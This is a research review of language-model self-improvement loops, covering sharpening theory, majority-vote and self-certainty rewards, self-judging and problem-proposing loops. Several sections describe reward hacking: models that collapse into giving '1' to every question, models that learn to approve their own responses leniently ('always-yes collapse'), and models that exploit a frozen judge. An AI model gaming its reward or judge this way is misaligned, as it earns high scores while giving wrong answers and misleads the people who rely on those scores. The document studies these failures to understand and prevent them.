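Song and colleagues ran the full loop on GSM8K with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and larger models took about as many rounds as smaller ones. When the score was the probability of "Correct", the gap vanished after one round.

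Accuracy alone overstated the early progress. After the first round, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models gained more accuracy than their gaps could explain, because they had learned to write their answers in the format the test required. This raised their scores without improving their mathematics.

The loop also reduced the variety of the answers. Over the rounds, pass@k rose when k was small but fell when it was large, so the models were losing rare correct solutions. To find out why, Song and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 7-billion-parameter model with other judges. Variety fell when the 72-billion-parameter model judged the answers, but not when an answer key was used. They conclude that the model was concentrating on wrong answers that the judge had accepted. This can't be the only cause, since Yue and colleagues saw a similar loss in models trained with checked rewards.

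### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, offer a theory of what such a loop converges to. They start from a self-generated reward, r(y|x), that depends only on the base model. Sharpening means moving probability towards the responses with the highest reward. Most of their theory uses the simplest choice,

r(y|x) = log π(y|x),

where π(y|x) is the base model's probability of giving response y to prompt x. The aim is then to make the model give its single most likely response nearly every time.

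Finding a language model's most likely response is hard because the model chooses one token at a time. Suppose the first token is A with a probability of 60% and B with 40%. Three endings are equally likely after A, so each complete response has a probability of 20%. Only one ending can follow B, so that response has a probability of 40%. Picking the most likely token at each step leads to A and a 20% response, and misses the 40% one. In general, finding the most likely response can take an impractical amount of computation, although the model can easily calculate the probability of any response it is given. Huang and colleagues treat the most likely response as a kind of hidden knowledge.

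A model is (ε, δ)-sharpened if, on at least a proportion 1 − ε of prompts, it gives the base model's most likely response with a probability of at least 1 − δ. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, for example, it must give that response at least 90% of the time on at least 95% of prompts. The definition doesn't require the response to be correct. The theory assumes that likely responses tend to be good, and only experiments can show whether that is true.

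Huang and colleagues analyse two ways of sharpening a model. In SFT-Sharpening, the model writes N responses to each prompt and then trains on the one with the highest reward (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning). RLHF-Sharpening uses reinforcement learning to maximise the average reward, minus a penalty of β times the KL distance from the base model. The best possible solution to that problem is

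π_new(y|x) ∝ π(y|x)^{1 + 1/β}.

With β = 1, this means squaring every probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives three answers to a question. The second pass in this table treats the result of the first as its new base model:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After one pass | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| After two passes | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

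If A is correct, accuracy rises from 50% to 87%. If B is correct, it falls from 30% to 11%, and another pass would take it below 2%. The procedure is the same in both cases and raises the model's confidence by the same amount.

The change also speeds up, because each pass squares the ratio of A's probability to B's. A fixed filter that slightly prefers A would multiply that ratio by the same amount each round. Here, A starts out 1.7 times as likely as B, then becomes 2.8 times as likely after one pass and 7.7 times after two.

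Across many questions, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most probable answer is correct. Suppose a model assigns these three probabilities on every question, and A is correct on 70% of questions and B on the rest. Accuracy rises from 44% to 53%, then to 64%, and approaches 70%. At that limit, the model is always wrong on the other 30% of questions, which it used to get right nearly a third of the time.

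If A is correct on 30% of questions and B on 70%, accuracy rises from 36.0% to 36.3% in the first round, then falls to 33.8% and approaches 30%. So a gain in the first round doesn't show that further rounds will improve accuracy.

### Good answers must already be likely enough

A model's own judgement, like an outside filter, can select only from the responses the model samples. Huang and colleagues use a coverage coefficient to measure how hard it is to find the model's most likely response by sampling. The coefficient is the average over prompts of 1/π(y*|x), where π(y*|x) is the probability that the model gives its most likely response y* to prompt x. If that probability is 50% on half the prompts and 1% on the rest, the coefficient is (2 + 100)/2, or 51, and the 1% prompts account for nearly all of it.

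In the worst case, any algorithm that learns only by sampling responses and reading their probabilities provably needs a number of samples at least proportional to this coefficient. SFT-Sharpening comes close to that minimum. RLHF-Sharpening can need far fewer samples for some classes of model if it explores unusual responses, but this result requires the best response to be clearly more likely than any other.

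Coverage is hard to achieve for long answers. If a solution has 200 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 90%, the whole solution has a probability of less than one in a billion. Huang and colleagues therefore also prove versions of their results that accept any response almost as likely as the best one.

Huang and colleagues tested seven models on six kinds of task, mostly in mathematics, science and logic. Choosing the most likely of 50 responses always beat taking one at random, and it often beat picking the most likely token at each step. They then trained two of the models on the selected responses. Compared with token-by-token selection, Phi3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by about 19% in relative terms on competition mathematics, but by less than 2% on GSM8K. They report the best checkpoint from each training run, so these figures may somewhat overstate the gains.

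In some cases, choosing from more responses lowered accuracy. One cause was a weak base model, whose probabilities were a poor guide to which responses were right. Another was a bias towards short responses, because every extra token lowers the total probability. A 20-token response with a probability of 80% per token is over 400 times as likely as a 100-token response with 90% per token. Dividing the log-probability by the length removes this bias. Both this and a majority vote generally gave larger improvements.

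### How solver and verifier converge

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe the whole course of training with two equations. Let U_s be the model's uncertainty about an ordinary response, measured as the average of −log π(y|x), and U_v its uncertainty about the response that it selects from several. Lower values stand for greater ability. The gap between them, G = U_s − U_v, drives both:

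dU_s/dt = −αE and dU_v/dt = −βE, where E ≈ kG − b.

Here α and β set how fast the solver and the verifier improve, and k and b are constants that Sun and colleagues fit to the data. They assume the solver improves faster (α > β), so the gap closes exponentially and both improvements level off.

Suppose U_s starts at 1.0, U_v starts at 0.6, and b is zero. If training doesn't change the verifier, the solver catches up and stops at 0.6. If the verifier improves half as fast as the solver, they meet at 0.2. The loop therefore goes further when the initial gap is larger or the verifier improves more during training.

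The exponential curves fit the measurements well, but Sun and colleagues chose the equations to match the observed behaviour rather than deriving them from how neural networks learn. The equations also can't hold in every case. If the verifier improved 80% as fast as the solver in this example, the two would meet at an uncertainty of −1.0, which is impossible. Low uncertainty also doesn't mean a model is correct. A model that always gives the wrong answer 398 to 17 × 24 has no uncertainty about its answer, so by this measure it has the highest possible ability.

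Sun and colleagues also studied a loop that gets limited help from a different model acting as verifier. Their equations predict that this help improves the final result by about the same amount whether it comes early or late, and their experimental results were consistent with this.

### Training to generate and training to verify

How far a loop can go therefore depends partly on whether a model becomes a better judge as it becomes a better solver. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, tested this with three Qwen2.5 models. They trained one version of each to solve mathematics problems and another only to judge whether its own solutions were correct. This table shows how accurately each version judged solutions written by a different model:

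| Parameters | Before training | After training to solve | After training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to solve problems hardly changed the smallest model's judgement and made the middle-sized model's worse, but it improved the largest model's judgement almost as much as training to judge did.

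Training in the other direction worked better, as the versions trained only as judges also became better at solving problems. Over six mathematics tests, they averaged 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4%, compared with 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9% for the versions trained to solve. They also wrote much shorter solutions. The largest used about a quarter as many tokens, although it did clearly worse on one of the harder tests. When Chen and colleagues gave a model partial solutions containing mistakes, the version trained as a judge was better at noticing and recovering from them. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the largest model its best average, 40.3%.

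The first of these findings is discouraging for a loop with no external objective. If solving improves while judgement stays the same, the solver catches up with the judge and the gain stops, as in the case where it levels off at 0.6. The second finding doesn't show that such a loop can avoid this by improving its own judgement, because Chen and colleagues trained their models to judge their own work using "correct" and "incorrect" labels from an answer key, which is an external objective. The experiments also covered only mathematics and fairly small models.

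### Can a closed loop gain information?

The data processing inequality implies that a closed loop can't add information about the task, but it can help the model use the information it already has. How much this limit matters depends on what the model is learning.

A model cannot learn a fact that could have been otherwise from its own judgement if it has no evidence about that fact. Suppose someone flips a coin and hides the result. However long the model reasons, it will be right only half the time. If it starts out leaning 51% towards heads, sharpening will eventually make it answer heads every time, with no gain in accuracy. The same applies to a date that never appeared in its training data and that nothing else in the data implies.

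Mathematics is different, because 17 × 24 can only be 408. The inequality comes from Shannon's information theory, which measures how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In that theory a fixed number has no uncertainty to reduce, so the mutual information between 408 and a model is zero, whether or not the model can multiply. Here the inequality becomes 0 ≤ 0, which doesn't stop the model from learning to multiply.

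*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) points out a similar problem with Kolmogorov complexity, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that prints it. A short program can start from a set of axioms, apply the rules of logic in every possible way, and eventually print every theorem that follows. By this measure, the theorems together contain hardly any more information than the axioms. Yet mathematicians spend their careers learning things from axioms they already accept. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, likewise learned to play at a superhuman level from the rules of its games and a training algorithm, both simple to describe.

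Both theories assume an observer with unlimited computing power, who would see every consequence of the axioms at once. For an observer with limited computing power, working out a consequence produces something new. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure, epiplexity, that accounts for this limit. Among the models that can run within a time limit, one gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the model and whatever it fails to predict. Epiplexity is the length of that model.

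In Conway's Game of Life, simple rules turn cells on a grid on and off. An observer with unlimited time needs only the rules, but one with limited time does better by learning which shapes recur and how they move. Running the rules therefore creates patterns worth learning, even though the rules determine every one of them. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) makes the same point about simulations in physics.

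Such data doesn't automatically improve a model. Finzi and colleagues note that epiplexity measures how much structure a model can absorb, not whether that structure helps with a particular task. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) applies the measure to self-improving loops and argues that the data must be neither too simple nor too hard for the current model. Even *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, which is sceptical of self-improvement, accepts that more computation can make fixed information more accessible, up to the limit set by the inputs.

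In mathematics that limit may be very far away. Suppose a model can reason for ten steps before it loses track. It can reach any result within ten steps of its premises, and after training it can use each of those results as a single step. The next round can reach results that rest on 100 basic steps, and the round after that 1,000. With unlimited computation and sound reasoning, such a loop could keep finding new theorems from the same axioms without new data.

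The reasoning has to be sound, though, because each round builds on the results of the last and errors multiply, as they do in iterated amplification. A proof verifier could reject bad steps, but it would be an external check. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proves that no general procedure can decide, for every change a program might make to itself, whether the change is an improvement. A model may still recognise particular improvements, just as people can check individual proofs although no program can decide every mathematical question. So in a closed loop on mathematics, the gain is likely to stop when the model can no longer tell its good steps from its bad ones, long before it has exhausted what follows from its premises.

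## Training on self-generated rewards: gains and collapse

In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) had a 540-billion-parameter language model answer questions many times and trained it on its own majority answers. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, rose from 74.4% to 82.1% without any labels. Early loops like this usually ran for only one or a few rounds. Since 2025, researchers have used self-generated rewards in reinforcement learning, where the model and its reward change together over hundreds of updates. Many of these runs improve quickly at first, but some end with a model that earns almost the maximum reward while getting nearly every question wrong.

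### Rewarding agreement

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, call their version self-rewarded training. Each update has four steps:

1. The program picks 16 questions and samples 32 solutions to each from the current model.
2. It finds the most common final answer to each question.
3. It gives a solution a reward of 1 if it ends in that answer, and 0 if it doesn't.
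4. Reinforcement learning makes solutions with above-average rewards more probable and the rest less probable.

Training with a checker differs only in the second step, where the program looks up the correct answer. Without a checker, suppose 45% of a model's solutions to 17 × 24 end in 398 and 30% end in the correct answer, 408. Solutions ending in 398, the most common answer, get a reward of 1, and all others get 0. The average reward is therefore 0.45. Relative to that average, solutions ending in 398 score +0.55 and those ending in 408 score −0.45, so the update makes the correct solutions less probable.

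Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues developed at about the same time, uses the same reward but trains on the test questions themselves. It can do this because it doesn't need the correct answers.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what the reward does to a single question. Let p be the probability of the majority answer, and let β set the penalty for moving away from the current model. If training on one round of votes ran to completion, the new probability would be

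p_new = p·e^{1/β} / (p·e^{1/β} + 1 − p).

With β = 1, the probability p of a majority answer that starts at 45% rises to 69%, then 86%, then 94%. Real training takes only a small step after each vote, so p rises more slowly. He et al. prove that p still approaches 1, as long as the majority answer never changes and every update makes it more probable. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and notes that it holds whether or not the majority is right.

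This is sharpening applied to final answers. Sharpening alone would raise accuracy to the share of questions whose original majority answer is correct, and hold it there. Actual training can end up above that level or far below it.

### Rewarding confidence

A vote needs final answers that a program can compare, whereas a confidence reward works for any text. Intuitor, a method that Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced, uses a measure called self-certainty:

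self-certainty(y) = −(1/TV) Σ_t Σ_j log[V·p_t(j)].

Here T is the number of tokens in the solution, V is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary, and p_t(j) is the probability the model gives token j at position t. The measure is zero when every token is equally likely and rises as the probabilities become more uneven. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give 0.43, while 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give 2.08. The measure doesn't depend on whether the likely token is a good choice.

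Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, on 7,500 competition mathematics problems. They sampled seven solutions to each problem and used GRPO to favour those with above-average scores. This table compares self-certainty with two other rewards on two mathematics tests and two programming tests:

| Reward | MATH500 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
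| No training | 54.4% | 67.3% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answer | 63.6% | 82.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Most common answer | 63.6% | 82.0% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 61.2% | 79.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Models rewarded for self-certainty did nearly as well in mathematics as models rewarded for correct answers, and clearly better in programming, although the training included no code. Zhao and colleagues think self-certainty transfers better because it rewards the whole solution and not just the final answer.

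Some of the gains probably have little to do with reasoning. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.2% on GSM8K before training and 71.1% after training with self-certainty. It produced repetitive text before training, so much of the improvement must have come from learning to write a coherent answer.

### Why wrong votes can still help

He and colleagues trained a model on 25 randomly chosen problems, one at a time, using a confidence reward. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial preference. The model's preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

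Training on many questions at once can raise accuracy more than sharpening each question separately. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites a TTRL experiment on MATH-500 in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority-vote accuracy rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. After training, even the model's average accuracy on a single attempt exceeded its original majority-vote accuracy, which separate sharpening could not achieve.

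Wilson and colleagues attribute this to the parameters that all questions share. In the Qwen3 models they measured, with 64 to 128 questions in a batch, a question's own reward accounted for less than 0.4% of the change in the model's output on that question. Nearly all the change came from the other questions. A single wrong label therefore does little harm, and wrong labels matter mainly when many of them push the model in the same direction.

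Random errors don't do this. Suppose each correct reward r, which is 0 or 1, has a probability ε of being flipped. Its average value becomes

(1 − ε)r + ε(1 − r) = ε + (1 − 2ε)r.

If a fraction ε of binary rewards is flipped at random, the expected reward is ε plus the true reward multiplied by 1 − 2ε. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the constant ε but keeps the factor 1 − 2ε. With 30% of the rewards flipped, the average update is 40% as strong but points in the same direction.

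Wilson and colleagues compared the direction of each update to Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the direction that correct labels would give. A score of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated, and −1 means opposite. Randomly flipping 20% of the labels left the score at about 1. Flipping the same proportion by a rule, which marked the longest correct solutions wrong and the shortest wrong solutions right, lowered the score to 0.29. With 31% flipped this way, it was −0.13, so training would have moved the model away from the right behaviour. Majority voting scored 0.997, because its errors differed from question to question. Self-certainty scored 0.90, or 0.97 after a correction for length.

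Training on majority votes can improve a model on questions it never trained on. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base this way for 20 updates and tested it on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After training, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would explain.

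Across nine successive updates, though, the errors tended slightly in the same direction and accumulated a little faster than independent errors would. Nine updates are too few to show the long-term effect, but other experiments ran for much longer.

### One answer to every question

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems and tested it on recent American mathematics competitions. On 12,000 problems from the MATH collection and on 919 older competition problems, voting worked about as well as correct labels. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, voting matched correct labels at first, but accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then fell, while training on correct labels kept improving the model. With each set, the model's peak accuracy under voting was roughly double its original accuracy.

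After 1,200 updates on DAPO, the model wrote incoherent text and gave 1 as the final answer to every question. Its reward had jumped just as its test accuracy collapsed. The same thing began to happen on MATH after more than two passes through the data.

A model that always answers "1" gets a perfect score, because all 32 of its solutions to each question agree. Solving every problem correctly also earns a perfect score, but the model must learn many different skills to do it, while answering "1" is a single habit that raises the reward on every hard question at once. Always answering "1" is an extreme case of the shared errors that Wilson and colleagues warn about.

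The proof by He and colleagues doesn't cover this kind of collapse, because it assumes that the majority answer to each question stays the same. Here the majority answer to 17 × 24 would change from 398 to 1. The collapse could plausibly start with questions on which the model's answers vary widely. If training on other questions makes 1 slightly more common, it can become the leading answer to some of these questions. It then earns a reward there too, which makes it even more common.

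A model may still be able to solve the problems after training collapses. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes Qwen2.5-3B after 846 updates on science questions with a majority-vote reward. The model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same on a question about a spinning wheel. The reward depended only on whether the final answers agreed, and they all did.

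### How other rewards fail

He and colleagues compared five self-generated rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using the DAPO problems. The rewards failed in three different ways:

| Reward | How the program calculates it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 for the most common answer, otherwise 0 | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | How far next-token probabilities are from equal, on average | Gradual decline |
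| Probability | Product of the probabilities of all tokens in the solution | Very short answers |
| Average log-probability | Mean log-probability of the tokens in the solution | Repetitive text |
| Negative entropy | Minus the average uncertainty about the next token | Repetitive text |

As in the sharpening experiments, multiplying probabilities favours short answers. Averaging removes this bias but rewards repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. If a model writes 100 tokens with a probability of 80% each, then pads its answer with 100 repeated tokens at 99% each, the average log-probability rises from −0.22 to −0.12, although the padding adds nothing.

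He et al. tried to prevent collapse by adjusting the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of solutions per question and the penalty for moving away from the original model. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. Even when they combined the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or roughly four passes through the data.

They conclude that collapse is a fundamental limitation of such rewards, not an engineering problem. The evidence is strong for the model they tuned most carefully, but that model is small, and others lasted for very different lengths of time. With a majority-vote reward, Llama-3.1-8B failed within 40 updates and Qwen2.5-1.5B within 200. At least 80% of the rewards were still correct when the run ended for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already trained on a stronger model's reasoning, so the claim that a model like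 this will eventually collapse is a prediction.

Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse when trained with majority voting also tended to gain more from training on correct labels. He et al. suggest using short training runs without labels to choose a model for reinforcement learning. In their comparison, this took less than a fifth of the computation of full training runs.

### When the author is also the judge

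A model can also reward itself by giving a verdict on its own answer. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, applied this to instructions with several requirements, such as writing exactly three bullet points, mentioning Paris and avoiding the word "travel". Another model turned each instruction into a checklist beforehand. The model in training wrote a response and then judged whether it met each requirement. With K requirements, and v_k equal to 1 for a "yes" and 0 for a "no", the basic reward is

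R = (1/K) Σ v_k.

A response that the model thinks meets two of three requirements earns 2/3.

Dash and colleagues trained Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere, and tested it on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check exactly. Without safeguards, the model's score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 updates. They call this failure always-yes collapse, because the model learns to approve almost any response.

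To see why, let π(y) be the probability that the model writes response y, and v(y) the score it gives that response as a judge. Its average reward is J = Σ π(y)v(y). Both π and v depend on the same parameters, so a small change to those parameters changes the reward by

∇J = Σ v(y)∇π(y) + Σ π(y)∇v(y).

The ∇π term comes from changing what the model writes, and the ∇v term from changing what it approves. With a separate, fixed judge, ∇v is zero, so the model can raise its reward only by writing responses that the judge scores higher.

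Suppose 40% of the model's responses are good, and it approves 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Its average reward is 0.36 + 0.12 = 0.48. If it learned to write good responses half the time, its reward would rise to 0.55. If it wrote no better but approved 40% of its bad responses, its reward would rise to 0.60. Approving everything would raise it to 1. The model can therefore get more reward by judging leniently than by writing better, and leniency may be much easier to learn.

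A developer can omit the ∇v term and train the model only on what it writes. This only partly protects the judge, because each update still changes the parameters the judge uses. If the judge happens to start giving higher scores to work of the same quality, nothing in the reward corrects it.

Even a fixed judge can be too lenient towards its own model's responses. Dash and colleagues point out that the responses a model can write most easily may also be the ones it overrates most. A judge that is accurate on responses from other sources can therefore be unreliable on the ones that determine the model's reward.

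An external reward also does not guarantee that a model stays a good judge. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found that models trained with checked rewards became better at judging final answers but could become worse at judging the reasoning behind them.

Some training loops in which a model judges its own answers do not collapse. He et al. trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on Countdown puzzles, which ask for a calculation that reaches a target number, such as making 26 from 3, 5 and 7 (3 × 7 + 5). Each model wrote a solution and then judged it. The judgements became less accurate around update 200, as the model found ways to exploit them, but they later recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. For a version of the smaller model that had already been trained to follow instructions, that share rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

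He and colleagues classify this reward as external because whether a calculation reaches its target is a matter of fact. But the verdict still comes from the model in training, so the reward is self-generated. The method probably worked because the model could reliably do the arithmetic in the check. The smaller base model succeeded with only one of the two judging prompts they tried, which suggests that the method depends heavily on the quality of the verdicts.

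### Fixed labels and separate judges

The most direct remedy is to stop the reward from changing along with the model. Shafayat and colleagues collected majority votes from the original model once and used them as fixed labels throughout training. Training became much more stable, and the model did about as well as it did with votes updated during training. With fixed labels, answering 1 to every question is rewarded only on questions whose label is 1.

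Stored labels are an external objective that prevents collapse into a single answer but preserves the original model's mistakes. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh votes, yet produced far less of the update that correct labels would have given. Shafayat and colleagues' full training runs suggest that this doesn't always hurt the final result.

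A frozen judge is riskier than a stored answer because it has to score text it has never seen. Zhao and colleagues found that a model learned to exploit confidence scores from a frozen copy of itself, but they didn't see this when the scores came from the current model. Dash and colleagues avoided the collapse by using the original Command R7B as a fixed judge, but after 200 updates the trained model scored 73.8% on IFEval, almost exactly where it started.

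Command R7B did much better with stronger judges. After 500 updates, it reached 84.2% with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge and 85.0% with GPT-OSS-120B, both open models from OpenAI. An exact rule-based checker brought it to 88.9%. These results support using a separate judge, but much of the improvement came from the other model's better judgement, so they provide little evidence of how far a model can improve by itself.

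Dash and colleagues also tried to make the model's judgement more stable while keeping it in both roles. They trained it as a judge on labelled examples and penalised "yes" verdicts on responses that had failed the checklist as a whole. With three verdicts per requirement, this brought the score to 75.6%. Adding the model's own confident verdicts on recent responses raised it to 76.3%, and taking eight verdicts instead of three raised it to 77.0%.

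This is an improvement on 73.9%, but these runs lasted only 100 updates, compared with 400 in the run that collapsed, so they don't show whether the safeguards prevent collapse or only delay it. The labelled examples also brought in outside information about what a correct verdict looks like.

### Stopping early and choosing the questions

Early stopping ends training before the model gets worse. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174, and used their correct answers to decide when to stop. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same point in training on every test, so this small sample was enough to keep most of the gain. Early stopping doesn't make further training safe, and it requires some correct labels.

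Training on easier questions delays collapse. Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the easiest third of DAPO, chosen either by the model's accuracy or by how often its answers agreed. They saw no collapse in three passes through this subset, and the model did about as well as one trained with correct labels on the full set. The reward soon levelled off at around 0.9, which left the model little to gain from a shortcut. The researchers expect collapse could still happen with longer training.

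Choosing questions by how much a model's answers agree needs no labels. It is a simple form of selective distillation, since the model learns only where its votes look reliable. But some confident votes are wrong. He et al. easily found DAPO questions on which more than 40% of a model's answers gave the same wrong result.

Very small datasets offered the best protection against collapse. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 updates on datasets of 32 to 16,384 questions. The model remained stable with 128 questions or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. Every run used the same number of updates, so less training doesn't explain the stability on small datasets. With 32 questions per batch, the model saw every question in the smallest dataset 600 times.

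Once all the solutions to a question agree, each gets exactly the average reward, so that question no longer changes the model. With 32 questions, the model quickly reaches this point by settling on a separate answer to each. A large set keeps supplying questions on which the model's solutions disagree, and a habit that produces agreement on every question becomes more valuable. He and colleagues also found that a model trained on 32 questions moved only about half as far from its original behaviour as one trained on 512.

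A small set therefore prevents collapse mainly by stopping learning, so it suits test-time training. On 40 competition problems, He et al. saw accuracy rise and then stay level. Shafayat et al. also found test-time training stable, but only modestly more accurate than a majority vote from the untrained model.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) compares a model's answers to a question with its answers to a rephrased version. On three Qwen models, accuracy fell sharply under ordinary majority voting but remained stable with this method. Rephrasing makes it harder for a model to be rewarded for mistakes that depend on the exact wording. It doesn't remove the incentive to collapse, since a model that answers 1 to both versions still gets the full reward.

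### Gains from random and wrong rewards

A reward can seem to work even when it is unrelated to correctness. Wilson and colleagues cite a finding by Shao and colleagues (2025) that Qwen models improve when trained on such rewards. A related experiment by He and colleagues used 32 questions on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. After the first 100 updates, none of the majority answers used as labels was correct, yet the model still improved on two competition tests.

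A random reward shouldn't teach a model anything directly. If a coin toss decides each solution's reward, good solutions are as likely to become more probable as less probable, so the average update is zero. In line with this, Wilson and colleagues found that the update from a random reward had no consistent direction in common with the update from correct labels. Any systematic gain must come from something else, such as habits from earlier training that almost any further training brings out, or the way the algorithm limits large updates. Test scores can also be misleading if a model has already seen the test problems.

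Rewarding the majority answer can be more useful for training than rewarding answers at random, even when the majority is wrong. A solution that reaches a popular wrong answer may still follow the required format, finish its calculation and contain many sound steps. Rewarding it over an unfinished or incoherent solution could help the model on other questions.

Improvement without labels therefore doesn't by itself show that a model can tell its good answers from its bad ones. Many of the experiments above used Qwen models, which are known to improve even with random rewards. A convincing test would train the same model with a random reward under the same conditions, and repeat the comparison on other model families. Zhao and colleagues report gains for Llama and OLMo models. Wilson and colleagues also found that majority votes pointed in the right direction on two Llama models, which is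 good evidence that the votes carried information about correctness, at least at the start of training.

Comparing the trained model with a majority vote from the original one also helps show whether training has extended what the model can solve. A model that only matches that vote has saved computation by learning to give in one attempt what it could already reach in many. In Wilson and colleagues' 20-update run, training on votes raised single-attempt accuracy by 23.7 percentage points, nearly as much as the 26.2 points from correct labels. It raised majority-vote accuracy over 64 attempts by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9 for correct labels.

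## Loops that write their own problems

A loop that grades its own answers still needs questions, and a fixed set stops being useful once the model's solutions to each question all agree. In some newer loops, the model also writes the questions. The supply is then endless and can get harder as the model improves, but the loop needs a way to tell whether a question makes sense and what its answer is.

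### The proposer and the solver

These loops give a language model two roles, a proposer that writes problems and a solver that tries to answer them. The solver earns a reward for correct answers, and the proposer earns one for problems that the solver gets right only some of the time. One model can play both roles, or two copies of it can train separately.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use two copies. The solver answers each new problem ten times, and the program treats the most common answer as correct. If p is the share of answers that match it, the proposer's reward is

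1 − 2|p − ½|,

minus a penalty for problems that resemble others in the same batch. Before the penalty, a problem earns 1 if half the answers match, 0.2 if nine out of ten match, and 0 if they all do.

Problems of medium difficulty are useful because the solver learns from differences between its attempts. Suppose it tries a problem ten times, earning 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the algorithm scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward. If five attempts succeed, they score +0.5 each and the other five score −0.5, so the absolute values of the scores add up to 5. If only one succeeds, it scores +0.9 and the other nine score −0.1, for a total of 1.8. If all ten succeed or all ten fail, the total is zero. The GRPO algorithm also divides by the spread of the rewards, which changes the first two totals to 10 and 6, so the half-solved problem still has the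 larger total.

Chance also affects whether the solver learns from a problem. A solver with a 10% chance of success on each attempt has a 35% chance of failing all ten and learning nothing. At 50%, the chance that all ten attempts get the same result is only 0.2%. Huang and colleagues also cite theoretical work that links how much a model can learn from a problem to the variance of its reward, p(1 − p), which is highest when the chance of success, p, is 50%.

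Other loops use different formulas. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, use a bell-shaped function of this variance, which also peaks at 50%. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use 1 minus the solver's success rate, or 0 if it always succeeds or always fails. This table compares the proposer's rewards, leaving out penalties:

| Share of attempts that succeed | R-Zero | SPICE | Absolute Zero |
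|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.10 |

Zhao and colleagues describe their reward as favouring moderate difficulty, although the formula gives the highest reward to problems the solver hardly ever gets right. In practice the preference is less extreme, because a very hard problem usually produces no successes and so gets no reward. With eight attempts per problem, the average reward is highest, at 0.65, when each attempt has about a 26% chance of success. It is 0.50 at a 50% chance and only 0.07 at a 1% chance.

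### Problems that a computer can check

Absolute Zero uses one model to both write problems and solve them, and runs Python to check that each problem is valid and find its answer. The model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The system rejects the problem if the program crashes, uses forbidden packages, or gives different outputs when run twice.

Suppose the proposer writes a program that doubles a number and adds 3, with 5 as the input. Python returns 13. The system can turn this into three kinds of problem:

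- Deduction: given the program and the input 5, find the output.
- Abduction: given the program and the output 13, find an input that produces it.
- Induction: given a description and some pairs of inputs and outputs, write a program that also works on hidden pairs.

Python checks the solver's answer in each case. The loop began with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and used no other outside problems.

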